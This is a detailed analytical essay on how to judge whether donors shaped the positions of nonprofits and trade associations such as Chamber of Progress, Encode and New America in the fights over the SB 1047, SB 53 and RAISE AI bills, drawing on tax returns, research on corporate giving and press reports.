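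Supporters of donor privacy argue that people will stop giving if they fear retaliation. The Buckeye Institute says the IRS audited it in 2013, shortly after it opposed an expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income people. It says some donors then stopped giving and others switched to small anonymous cash gifts. This is evidence that donors were afraid, though it doesn't establish that the audit was political. Leaks are a more concrete worry. Hackers and leakers exposed donor lists more than a dozen times between 2010 and 2022, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads 18 States in Protecting First Amendment Rights* (2025).

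FIRE filed a brief supporting Buckeye, together with the animal-rights group PETA and others. FIRE defends freedom of association, so one would expect it to take this side, and the brief isn't a sign that it has donors to hide.

The IRS argues for donor reporting on the grounds that the tax deduction subsidizes gifts to charities, so the government has an interest in checking who gives and how much. Campaigners for public disclosure argue more broadly that people can't judge political messages without knowing who paid for them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers and a few of their leaders and investors gave, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, to industry-affiliated super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. That figure concerns elections, but the campaigners' argument also applies to a charity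 that asks legislators to treat its advice as disinterested.

The rules for Schedule B treat a large technology company the same as a person who supports an unpopular cause, although fear of harassment is a much better reason to shield the person than the company.

### Which years are public

A group must file Form 990 by the 15th day of the fifth month after its fiscal year ends, but it can get an automatic six-month extension. A group can therefore file its return ten and a half months after the year it covers, and the return may take longer to appear in databases. The year printed on the form is the one in which the fiscal year began, so a "2024" return may cover a fiscal year that ended in June 2025.

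| Fiscal year | Normal deadline | Extended deadline | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023–June 2024 | November 2024 | May 2025 | First committee hearings on SB 1047 |
| Calendar 2024 | May 2025 | November 2025 | All of SB 1047's passage and its veto |
| July 2024–June 2025 | November 2025 | May 2026 | Final passage and veto of SB 1047; legislature's passage of RAISE |
| Calendar 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 | Passage and signing of SB 53 and RAISE |
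| July 2025–June 2026 | November 2026 | May 2027 | Final passage and signing of SB 53; signing and amendment of RAISE |
| Calendar 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 | Amendment of RAISE |

As of early December 2026, returns covering the whole SB 1047 dispute should be public. The extended deadline for calendar-year 2025 returns passed on 16 November, so a group that uses the calendar year should be able to supply its return for the year of SB 53, even if the databases don't have it yet. A group whose fiscal year ends in June may not file the return covering SB 53's signing until May 2027. State lobbying reports come out much sooner, so they are often the first financial record of a recent dispute.

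Even in a complete set of returns, a grant can appear in a misleading year. A charity that uses accrual accounting, which records income when a donor promises it, may count nearly all of a three-year grant in the first year. The foundation's Form 990-PF lists each payment in the year the foundation made it. If such a grant began in 2023, the charity's reported contributions could fall sharply in 2024, while legislators were debating SB 1047, even though it hadn't lost a funder.

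## Telling donor influence from shared belief

If tax returns show that a technology company funded an institute, and the institute then opposed a bill the company disliked, the explanation could be donor influence or donor selection, in which the company chose the institute because it already agreed. Telling the two apart requires evidence that would look different in each case. Six possible sources are timing, the donor's share of the budget, positions that go against the donor's interests, agreement with groups that lack such funding, similarity of wording, and direct contact. Economists have used timing and wording to study thousands of nonprofits at once.

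### What research on corporate gifts has found

The best evidence that gifts affect what nonprofits tell the government comes from federal regulation. Agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, which anyone can read. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the grants that large companies' foundations reported on their tax returns. Its data covered 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received corporate grants and commented at least once.

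A company and a nonprofit were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule in a given year if the company had given to the nonprofit that year or the year before. The study compared each pair with itself over time, so lasting shared interests, such as those of a drug company and a medical charity, can't alone explain the result. The increase was still 46% after adjusting for years in which either one was unusually active, and with that adjustment, gifts made the year after the comments showed no such link. But shared comments are rare. Only 0.175% of all possible pairs commented on the same rule in a given year, and the 76% increase amounts to about 0.13 percentage points.

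The wording of the comments also became slightly more similar. The researchers used software to score how similar the words in two comments were. A recent gift was associated with a score 6.1% of a standard deviation higher, which is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. They also checked whether companies might be funding groups that used the same words to argue the opposite. They found no sign of that, but they also didn't find that the comments became more similar in tone.

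Agencies seemed to pay more attention to a company when one of its recent grantees had also commented. In those cases, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was about 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. Because this measures the agency's discussion of comments rather than the rule's binding text, it is evidence more of attention than of a changed outcome.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations, which correspond roughly to donor influence and donor selection. In the first, "comments for sale", nonprofits change what they write in return for money. In the second, "comments facilitation", a company finds nonprofits that already agree with it about a coming rule and gives them the means to comment. Bertrand and colleagues point out that the second explanation requires companies to time their gifts very precisely. That is plausible, since large companies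 employ specialists who watch the agencies every day. The study is strong evidence that gifts and comments are correlated, but it doesn't show how often a gift changed anyone's view.

One of their examples fits both explanations. Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes affordable housing and credit for low-income families and minorities. The next year, the bank and the institute both objected to a proposed mortgage rule that would have favored loans with large down payments. The bank had an obvious commercial reason to object, but a group that wants poorer families to own homes would dislike a 20% down payment even without the grant.

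A companion study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), examines why companies give. It counts how many of the issues a company lobbied on fell under each Congress member's committees. As that overlap grew, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the member's district. Giving to a district fell when its member left office but later recovered. Nonprofits with a politician on the board were more than four times as likely to receive a corporate foundation's grant as similar nonprofits without a politician on the board.

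The authors estimate that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving is politically motivated, or about $1.13 billion in 2014. They compared gifts with contributions from companies' political action committees (PACs), which they assumed to be entirely political. Charitable gifts responded to committee overlap 6.3% as strongly as PAC contributions did (0.040 against 0.637). They also assumed that a committee seat increases the usefulness of both kinds of spending equally. If the increase were twice as large for PAC contributions as for charitable gifts, the estimate would double to 12.6%.

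*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* is good evidence that some companies give to charity for political reasons. It offers little evidence about whether the recipients are independent, because the companies want to please politicians, who can take credit for a local charity, and the charity needn't say anything about policy. Companies may have a similar way to please politicians in California. AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million on state politics there in 2025, including donations to nonprofits that others had asked them to support, according to CalMatters' *Tech Giants are Spending More Than Ever to Shape California Politics*. The oil and gas industry spent about as much, according to Route Fifty (2026).

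### How far the findings carry

Applying the 76% figure to a national advocacy group with thousands of donors would be a mistake. The median nonprofit in *Hall of Mirrors* commented on a single rule in 14 years. For a local charity that comments so rarely, a grant may well determine whether it writes to an agency at all, whereas a civil-liberties group with staff lawyers comments on legislation as part of its regular work. Bertrand and colleagues found that gifts had less effect on whether research and policy groups commented, but they describe that result as marginally significant at best.

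The average for all 11,000 nonprofits also doesn't show how much each one needed the money. A company that supplies 40% of a group's income has more leverage than one that supplies 1%. The study may understate influence because it covers only grants from corporate foundations. It leaves out gifts that companies made directly or executives made personally, which the researchers couldn't trace, and a donor who wanted to hide something would probably prefer those routes.

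There is less evidence about AI policy in particular. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, civil-society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. The paper concludes that there is little evidence that industry captures regulators through comments alone by swamping them with technical information. But it sorted commenters by type of organization and didn't trace their donors. A think tank that took most of its money from technology companies could still count as civil society, so the study can't show whether donors shaped what such groups wrote.

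Selection may matter more than influence over the long run. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose views and methods already suit them and then leave them alone. The funded researchers publish more and win promotion, so their approach spreads even though nobody changed their mind. The article argues from earlier research into tobacco, drugs and sugar, and it doesn't measure how common the practice is in AI. The same process could work on policy institutes. A foundation that funds fellowships for twenty years may decide who is available to run an institute, and those people would pass any test of sincerity.

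### The six tests

Timing is usually the easiest evidence to check. If a group published a view before it received the money, the money can't have created the view, though it may have discouraged the group from changing its mind. The group may also have taken the position in the hope of attracting money. Money that came first is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the company may have chosen the group after hearing in private what it later said in public. A reversal after receiving money is much stronger evidence. Save the Children campaigned for soda taxes in several states, received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009, and dropped the campaign in 2010, according to research that Bertrand and colleagues cite.

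The earlier statement has to be about the same issue. If a group argued in a 1990s brief that computer code is speech, it evidently didn't invent its argument about model weights to please a donor in 2024. But the brief doesn't show that the group would have spent its lawyers' time on SB 1047 without the donor, because money can change which issues a group works on without changing its beliefs.

A donor's share of a group's budget indicates how much the group would lose by offending the donor, but it can't show whether fear of that loss changed what the group did. Donors who want the same thing should count together, since ten technology companies that each give 3% supply 30% of the budget. Even a small share can matter. A $200,000 grant might be 1% of a large charity's income and still pay the salaries of everyone there who works on AI. Some donors do punish criticism. After the St. Louis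 branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organization, criticized coal to the Environmental Protection Agency, Peabody Coal told the branch, "We only give money to our friends," and stopped its grants.

If a group opposes its funder on an issue where the funder stands to lose money, that is good evidence that the group can act independently. The test only works if we know what the funder wants, and companies in the same industry often want different things. A search company and a startup investor may disagree about antitrust law but agree about SB 1047. The group's disagreement with its funder also has to be about something important, because a group could criticize a funder over something trivial to look independent. Even a serious disagreement over privacy or antitrust shows only how the group behaved on that issue, and the funder may have cared more about the AI bill.

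Groups with no industry money are the closest thing to a control group. If several of them object to the same clause for the same reasons, money isn't needed to explain why a funded group objects too. But US nonprofits have to disclose little of the industry money they receive, so it is hard to be sure that a group has none. Unfunded groups may also have taken their arguments from a funded one, particularly on a technical bill that few people have read closely. If they disagree with the funded group, that doesn't prove donor influence, because people who share a principle often disagree about how to apply it.

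Shared wording suggests contact or a common source. In 2014 the NAACP's Florida conference filed comments that repeated Florida Power and Light's lobbying materials word for word, after receiving $225,000 from the utility. The conference's director later said it was clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities. Most shared wording is less damning, since coalition partners sign joint letters openly and two critics of one bill will quote the same sentences from it. The company may also have copied the nonprofit, so the reader needs to know which text came first. The average difference that Bertrand and colleagues measured is too small to notice by reading two letters side by side.

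The strongest evidence of donor influence is a record of the donor asking for a change, as in an email, or requiring one, as in a grant agreement. A meeting by itself is little evidence, because companies and nonprofits talk to each other all the time. When Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million to an anti-obesity group called the Global Energy Balance Network, it edited the group's mission statement, and a Coca-Cola executive suggested content for the website and had a say in choosing the group's leaders. The public found out because the Associated Press obtained the emails. Such documents rarely come out except through leaks, lawsuits and investigations, so their absence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

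None of the first five tests is good at detecting silence. If a group drops a critical report to protect a grant, there is no text to compare and no position to put a date on, so only someone with inside information is likely to notice.

### New America and Open Markets

A dispute at New America, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, made some of that inside information public. Barry Lynn ran its Open Markets program, which criticized monopolies, including Google. The Intercept (2017) reported that New America had received $21 million over the years from Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, who was executive chairman of Google's parent company. The Intercept also obtained Lynn's side of his correspondence with New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter.

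In June 2016, Open Markets held a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren warned about monopolies. Slaughter was about to meet Google's top lobbyist, and she asked Lynn why his colleagues and Google hadn't been told about the event in advance. Lynn replied that he had told colleagues, and that it wasn't standard practice to notify outside companies about his work. Slaughter wrote back, "Just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others," and mentioned that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google.

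A year later the European Commission fined Google $2.7 billion for favoring its own shopping service, and Open Markets published a 150-word statement applauding the fine. The New York Times reported that Schmidt told Slaughter he was unhappy about the statement. It disappeared from New America's website for a time. A couple of days later, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets and New America should "part ways", which meant nearly ten staff and unpaid fellows would leave, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*. New America dismissed Lynn on 30 August 2017, the day the Times published its story.

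In a New America statement (2017), Slaughter called the implication that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false" and blamed Lynn's "repeated refusal to adhere to New America's standards of openness and institutional collegiality". She added that Google had known the program's views for more than ten years. Google said that it respected the independence and personnel decisions of the groups it supports and would keep funding New America (Hackett, 2017, *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader*).

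Slaughter's public denial rejects the idea that Google lobbied to expel Open Markets, but doesn't address whether Schmidt complained. New America edited the denial the next day, changing what the Times "alleges" to what it "implies". Slaughter went further in a private email, telling Lynn that she wasn't basing the decision on any response from Google. Lynn's account of the same conversation is that Google's reaction to the statement was the reason. Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) reports that Sarah Miller, a member of Lynn's team, said Slaughter had told Lynn about a message from Schmidt. But Miller was relaying what Slaughter reportedly told Lynn, so her account can't settle the matter.

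The 2016 email is the best evidence, because Slaughter wrote it before any public dispute. It shows that she considered a funder's likely reaction when managing a program that criticized the funder, and that she told the program's director so. That is donor influence even if Google never asked for anything. Her reason for dismissing Lynn in 2017 is less certain. The sequence of events supports his explanation, but New America had housed Open Markets for over a decade while receiving Google's money, and Slaughter said that colleagues had found his conduct troubling for more than a year.

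Without the emails, an outsider would have had little evidence to judge whether the donor had influenced New America. The group had published sharp criticism of one of its largest known donors, so until the week that criticism became a problem, it would have done well on the test of whether a group departs from its funder's interests.

### How much each piece of evidence should count

Most groups will pass some tests and fail others, so a reader needs a way to combine the results. One way is to ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the position were donor-driven and how likely if it were principled, meaning that the group would have taken it anyway. The ratio of those two probabilities is the amount by which the evidence should change the odds:

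new odds = old odds × (probability if donor-driven ÷ probability if principled)

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real groups. They start from even odds that donors drive a group's opposition to a bill.

| Evidence | Probability if donor-driven | Probability if principled | Ratio | Estimate that the position is donor-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
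| The group opposes the bill, as its funder does | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| It also takes one stance against the funder's interest | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | About 23% |

Opposing the bill only slightly raises the odds that a group is donor-driven, from 1 (50%) to 1.5 (60%), because a principled group of this kind would probably have opposed it too. A single stance against the funder changes the estimate much more, cutting the odds from 1.5 to 0.3 (about 23%), because a donor-driven group would rarely take such a stance.

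A group's position is stronger evidence of donor influence when it is out of character. If a group usually favored regulation, and so had only a 0.1 probability of opposing the bill on principle, its opposition would raise the estimate from 50% to 90%. A free-market institute's opposition to a new regulation is much weaker evidence, because the institute would probably have opposed it anyway.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 20% would rise to 27% after the opposition, then fall to 7% after the stance against the funder. The last row assumes that the group's disagreement with its funder was serious. If donor-driven groups often staged small disagreements to look independent, the probability of 0.1 might be 0.3, and the estimate would fall only from 60% to 47%.

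Multiplying together the ratios for five blog posts that repeat one argument would produce false confidence, because the posts aren't independent signs of what a group believes. The calculation also has only two categories, and "principled" includes donor selection. An estimate of 23% therefore means that the group probably reached its view by itself, but its funders may still have picked it for that view and helped it reach more people.

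### The same tests for the bills' supporters

Supporters of frontier AI bills also have funders, including philanthropists who worry about extreme risks from AI. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated action fund sponsored SB 1047, took money from Open Philanthropy. That grantmaker, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main philanthropic vehicle of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Center's Dan Hendrycks was also an adviser to xAI, so this side has company ties too. Garry Tan, the head of startup investor Y Combinator and an opponent of the bill, dismissed a list of supporters linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk, as "EA just doing EA things".

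Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 1047 and later worked on SB 53, has different known donors. Its founder said in 2023 that its main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. In 2024 Encode received $125,000 from Hopelab, which belongs to the same network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. The article is hostile to Encode and covers its campaign for Utah's HB 286. It also describes the Secure AI Project, which campaigned for the same bill and whose chief executive spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. That past job is a sign of a shared outlook, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy funded the project.

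The more natural explanation here is that the donors chose a group that already agreed with them. A grantmaker that fears catastrophic AI risk will look for groups with the same fear, just as a libertarian foundation looks for groups that distrust regulation. A reader who treats the libertarian foundation's grant as proof of a bought opinion has to treat the other grantmaker's the same way. A technology company does usually have a product that the bill would affect, while a philanthropist may not. But a group can fear losing a grant whatever the donor's motive, and the amounts above don't show what share of Encode's budget they supplied.

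Encode and the Secure AI Project told the Examiner that they work with both parties. That answers the article's main charge of hidden partisanship, but doesn't address whether donors affect their positions. Mike Watson of the conservative Capital Research Center, quoted in the article, suggests a better test, based on timing. He sees nothing inherently wrong with conservative groups taking liberal money, but becomes skeptical when they move left as the money comes in. The article contains no evidence that either group changed its position on AI after a grant.

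Anthropic's support for SB 53 is a different case because a company has a direct interest in a bill that regulates it. Anthropic had been unenthusiastic about SB 1047, and Goldman reports that its chief executive thought the regulation came too early. By 2025 it was backing SB 53, a narrower bill that required large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law probably demanded less new work from it than from a rival without one. That gave it a commercial reason to support the bill, though it may also have sincerely believed in it. Its motives are not evidence about the nonprofits that supported the same bill, unless Anthropic also paid them.

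OpenAI used subpoenas to try to find out who funded its critics. In August 2025, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53, the company subpoenaed both the group and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode, and for Encode's communications with him and with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin answered that there were no such documents, according to *OpenAI #15* by the blogger thezvi, who is critical of the company.

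At least seven nonprofits said that OpenAI had subpoenaed them, and six of those had no part in the Musk lawsuit, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*, a summary of press reports. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, as saying that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". Johnston said the company instead wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

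OpenAI defended the subpoenas as an ordinary part of the Musk case. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether new critics had coordinated with Musk and who was paying for their campaigns. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on aligning it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The company's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest. Calvin replied that OpenAI couldn't believe Encode was "an organization of people who just, like, actually care about this", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

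It was reasonable for OpenAI to check whether Musk funded Encode, since the group had taken his side on some points in court. But agreeing with Musk about OpenAI's restructuring is poor evidence of being funded by him, just as agreeing with Google about SB 1047 is poor evidence of being funded by Google. Encode's known grants from other donors are consistent with its denial, though they can't prove it. The Decoder, relying on the subpoena recipients' accounts, reports that OpenAI also demanded communications about SB 53, which is harder to justify as a search for Musk's money. Several nonprofits said the subpoenas had caused them practical harm, including insurers refusing to cover them. Subpoenas can produce direct evidence of funding that public records lack, but they can also frighten groups that have nothing to hide.

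Money from AI companies isn't all on one side of the dispute, either. Campaign Legal Center counted $180 million ahead of the 2026 elections from donors including Anthropic, which supported SB 53, and Greg Brockman and Marc Andreessen, who back the super PAC that made the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor its first target. Readers therefore can't tell which position the money would favor just from knowing that a group is "funded by the AI industry." Anyone who makes that charge needs to name the company and show what it wanted from the bill.

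## Chamber of Progress and other trade associations

Unlike most trade associations, Chamber of Progress claims some independence from its funders. It gets nearly all its income from technology companies but says they can't vote on or veto its positions. That may well be true, but companies have other ways to shape what an association does.

### Origins and income

Adam Kovacevich launched Chamber of Progress in March 2021. He had led Google's policy and external affairs team, run government relations at the scooter company Lime, and worked for Democrats in Congress. According to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021), the group would advocate policies that the industry supported as pressure from regulators grew. Axios named 13 initial partners, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Uber. Two of the others, Waymo and Wing, belong to Google's parent company.

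Chamber of Progress is a business league, the tax category for trade associations, so donations to it are not tax-deductible. These figures come from its tax returns, as summarized in ProPublica's *Chamber Of Progress*.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.15 million | $0 | $0.15 million |
| 2021 | $10.6 million | $6.2 million | $4.6 million |
| 2022 | $29.9 million | $24.2 million | $10.3 million |
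| 2023 | $8.7 million | $6.5 million | $12.4 million |
| 2024 | $9.7 million | $8.2 million | $14.0 million |

Chamber of Progress has reported at least 92% of its revenue each year since 2021 as "program services", a category that covers fees rather than gifts. It reported $825,000 in contributions in 2021 and none in the next three years. Even an unredacted Schedule B, which lists contributors, therefore wouldn't identify the companies paying these fees.

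Chamber of Progress's revenue peaked in 2022, before any state had a frontier AI bill. Salaries made up only about 7% of its spending that year, and the rest may have gone to advertising or consultants. Revenue rose by about 12% in 2024, the year of the SB 1047 campaign. The increase doesn't show that anyone paid for the campaign, because the group was also working on copyright and cryptocurrency.

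### Which companies pay

Chamber of Progress's partners in October 2025 included Airbnb, Amazon, Apple, Coinbase, Google, Intuit, Midjourney, Nvidia, Ripple, Uber and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), according to *'Progressive' Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (Dayen, 2025). Several have a direct stake in frontier models. Google and Amazon develop their own models and have invested in Anthropic, Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, and a16z invests in AI startups. Midjourney makes an image generator, which was not the main focus of the frontier bills.

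Meta is the only partner with a stake in frontier AI known to have left since 2024. It was a founding partner, as Facebook, and a June 2024 Hollywood Reporter article quoted by Currier (2025) still described it as a member. By October 2025, Dayen was calling it a past partner. Meta was therefore probably paying the Chamber when the SB 1047 campaign began, but it may have left before the veto.

Axios did not name Apple, Nvidia, Midjourney or a16z among the Chamber of Progress's partners in 2021. Apple had joined by June 2024, and Midjourney seems to have as well. Nvidia and a16z could have joined at any time between the launch and 2025. The date matters most for a16z, because the firm ran its own campaign against SB 1047. An archived partner page from early 2024 would show which of the four had joined by then.

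### The campaigns against the three bills

Todd O'Boyle, the Chamber's senior director of technology policy, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee to oppose SB 1047 on 11 March 2024, three weeks before the hearing. In the letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) objected that the bill regulated the companies that develop models instead of the people who misuse them. O'Boyle also thought it was "effectively impossible" to determine that a model was safe before training it, since nobody would yet know what it could do.

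O'Boyle's other main argument was that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players", because it treated "derivative" models, which are built on existing ones, more lightly than new models. Google and Meta lobbied against the bill themselves, which they would have had little reason to do if it had mainly protected them from new rivals. So the complaint, though unexpected from a group that Google helps to fund, is weak evidence that the Chamber puts principle above its partners' interests. The argument was also well suited to Democratic legislators who distrust large technology companies.

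The Chamber says it later raised concerns at hearings in both houses. On 28 August it announced that it and seven other organizations, including trade associations and free-market institutes, had signed a letter asking Newsom for a veto. The extract in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) calls the bill's catastrophic harms "theoretical" and contrasts them with real compliance costs and uncertainty about which models the bill would cover. R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill* quotes the signers calling the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even after the August amendments. The Chamber's view of the nearly final text is therefore on record, unlike EFF's.

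Chamber of Progress's reasons for opposing SB 53 are harder to find. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) prints no argument from the group, only the joint letter from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet.

The Chamber is the first of nine signers of a letter about RAISE to New York's legislative leaders, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The signers objected to annual audits, to fines that grew with a developer's spending on computing, and to liability for what other people do with a model. They wanted laws against specific misuses of AI instead. They also asked why, if models were inherently dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, a computing project run with the state's universities. The question was fair, though a legislator could reply that a public research project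 is easier for the state to supervise.

Chamber of Progress kept opposing the RAISE Act after it passed. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* names the group and NetChoice as industry groups that were still fighting the bill while Hochul considered changes.

### How much of the argument was about speech

Very little of Chamber of Progress's case against the bills concerned free speech. Neither O'Boyle's March 2024 letter nor the RAISE letter makes a First Amendment argument. On its SB 1047 campaign page, the group put the constitutional objection last, after sections on unfairness to startups, vague requirements and the threat of perjury charges.

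The page also supports that objection by citing *Reno v. ACLU* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* as evidence that the Supreme Court protects programming language as speech, but neither case decided whether software code is speech. Both were about content that people read, watch or play. The Court struck down limits on indecent material online in *Reno* and a ban on selling violent video games to children in *Brown*. Lower-court rulings on encryption software would have been more relevant.

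The Chamber's interest in free speech predates SB 1047, however. A list of its filings includes a 2022 brief in a case between Washington state and Meta, and a March 2023 brief in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the challenge to California's law on children's online safety. In 2026 the Chamber's Robert Singleton told Oregon legislators that SB 1580 was unconstitutional partly because it would require Google to do business with various websites. Meta had been a partner since the Chamber's launch, and Google was still one in 2025. The Chamber may believe all these arguments, but it tends to make them when a state is regulating its partners.

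An advocate may also leave its most sincere argument until last because others are more likely to persuade legislators. Even so, the Chamber's work on frontier AI bills was mostly about cost, liability and competition, and it would be misleading to call it a free-speech campaign.

### What "no vote or veto" rules out

The Chamber of Progress says, "Our corporate partners do not have a vote on or veto over our positions." This statement appears at the end of its press releases and in its National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*, which begins "We're not just another business group." The Chamber adds that it doesn't speak for individual companies and stays true to its principles when partners disagree. Kovacevich told Axios in 2021 that partners wouldn't sit on the board, and said this set the Chamber apart from other groups in Washington.

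If the statement is accurate, Google can't block a position by voting against it, and a majority of partners can't adopt one over the staff's objections. This matters most when partners disagree, because the staff can take a side without finding wording that everyone will accept. It also means readers can't infer Apple's view of SB 53 from the Chamber's.

The promise doesn't cover the group's purpose. Kovacevich founded the Chamber to promote policies that the industry supports, and companies could see that before they joined and paid. They didn't need a vote to get an organization that was skeptical of new duties on developers.

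The promise also doesn't stop partners from talking to the staff. Dayen reports that leaked emails show ongoing coordination between Google and the Chamber, and that several of Kovacevich's colleagues and board members had worked with him at Google. A lawyer at Wilson Sonsini who co-wrote a brief for the Chamber and NetChoice in support of Anthropic was also defending Google in a copyright case. Dayen's article, published in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, is hostile to the Chamber. The personal connections are easy to check, but they don't show that Google dictated any position on an AI bill.

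Partners can also weaken a trade group by ending or cutting their payments, as happened with the Internet Association, an older group. When Microsoft and Uber left it in November 2021, Microsoft told Gizmodo that it reviews its memberships to "ensure alignment with our policy agenda". Google, Amazon and Meta stayed but reportedly planned to cut their payments. A company that reviews its memberships this way can influence an association without a veto, because the staff know it can leave.

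Chamber of Progress has reasons to care whether its corporate partners renew their support. It has a director of company partnerships and development who previously raised corporate support for a think tank, according to Chamber of Progress' *Brett Fleming*. But its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about 20 months of spending at that year's rate, so it could probably afford to lose one partner over a matter of principle, but not several of the largest.

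The Chamber's choice of issues shows its partners' interests most clearly. Its filings include a letter on New York City's short-term rental rules, a report on self-driving vehicles and a paper praising a cryptocurrency bill. These issues clearly matter to Airbnb, Waymo and Coinbase, which have all been partners at some point. But in November 2022 the Chamber also asked Congress to investigate abortion-related charges at the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, an issue with no clear connection to its partners' businesses.

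In March 2024, two weeks after its first SB 1047 letter, the Chamber filed a comment asking a federal agency to allow both open and closed AI models. Meta was publishing the weights of its main models, while Google kept its best ones private. The position suited both companies, so we can't infer from it what the Chamber would do if it had to choose between them.

In 2021, the Chamber backed higher corporate taxes to help pay for President Biden's infrastructure plan. This is the best candidate for a stance against its partners' interests, since the taxes would have cost them money. But the taxes would have applied to every large company, and supporting them helped a new group win the trust of Democrats. There is no well-known case of the Chamber campaigning for a regulation that a major partner was fighting. Such a case would be much better evidence of independence than the governance statement,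 and the Chamber could easily publicize one if it existed.

### What the partners wanted

Chamber of Progress and its best-known funders opposed SB 1047. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) describes the a16z partner as the leader of a "winning crusade" against the bill. Google and Meta also opposed it, so the Chamber's position doesn't need a separate explanation.

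On SB 53, by contrast, none of the partners Dayen named appears on the committee's list, for or against, so the companies left it to their associations to take public positions. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill would formalize what many developers were already doing, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar practices. If so, the bill would have required relatively little change from Google. Yet the Chamber opposed it outright, while CCIA and TechNet asked for amendments. The Chamber may have been defending startups or a general principle, or committee staff may have carried its position over from an earlier version of the bill.

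Three months later, AI companies and startups were urging Hochul to make RAISE more like California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). They could want this without having liked SB 53 all along, since it was already law and a company that had to comply in California would gain from having the same rules in New York.

Tech:NYC also softened its tone. Its president, Julie Samuels, was the Chamber's unpaid treasurer in 2024. In June 2025, the group said that RAISE and other bills would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI" (Tech:NYC, 2025). After Hochul negotiated changes and signed the act, Samuels thanked her for her commitment to "responsible and balanced AI policy" (*Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*). Tech:NYC may have softened its tone because it won amendments, not because it changed its mind.

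Some partners wanted to do more than defeat individual bills. In 2025, a16z and OpenAI supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Fortune (2025). The House passed a version, but the Senate removed it. That August, Google, Meta and OpenAI were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

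Chamber of Progress doesn't join everything its funders support. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names, including a16z, Meta, Microsoft, NetChoice and TechNet, but not Chamber of Progress. As a center-left group, it has an obvious reason to stay off a Republican senator's list. Google and Amazon aren't on the list either, so the group's absence doesn't show that it went against its largest partners.

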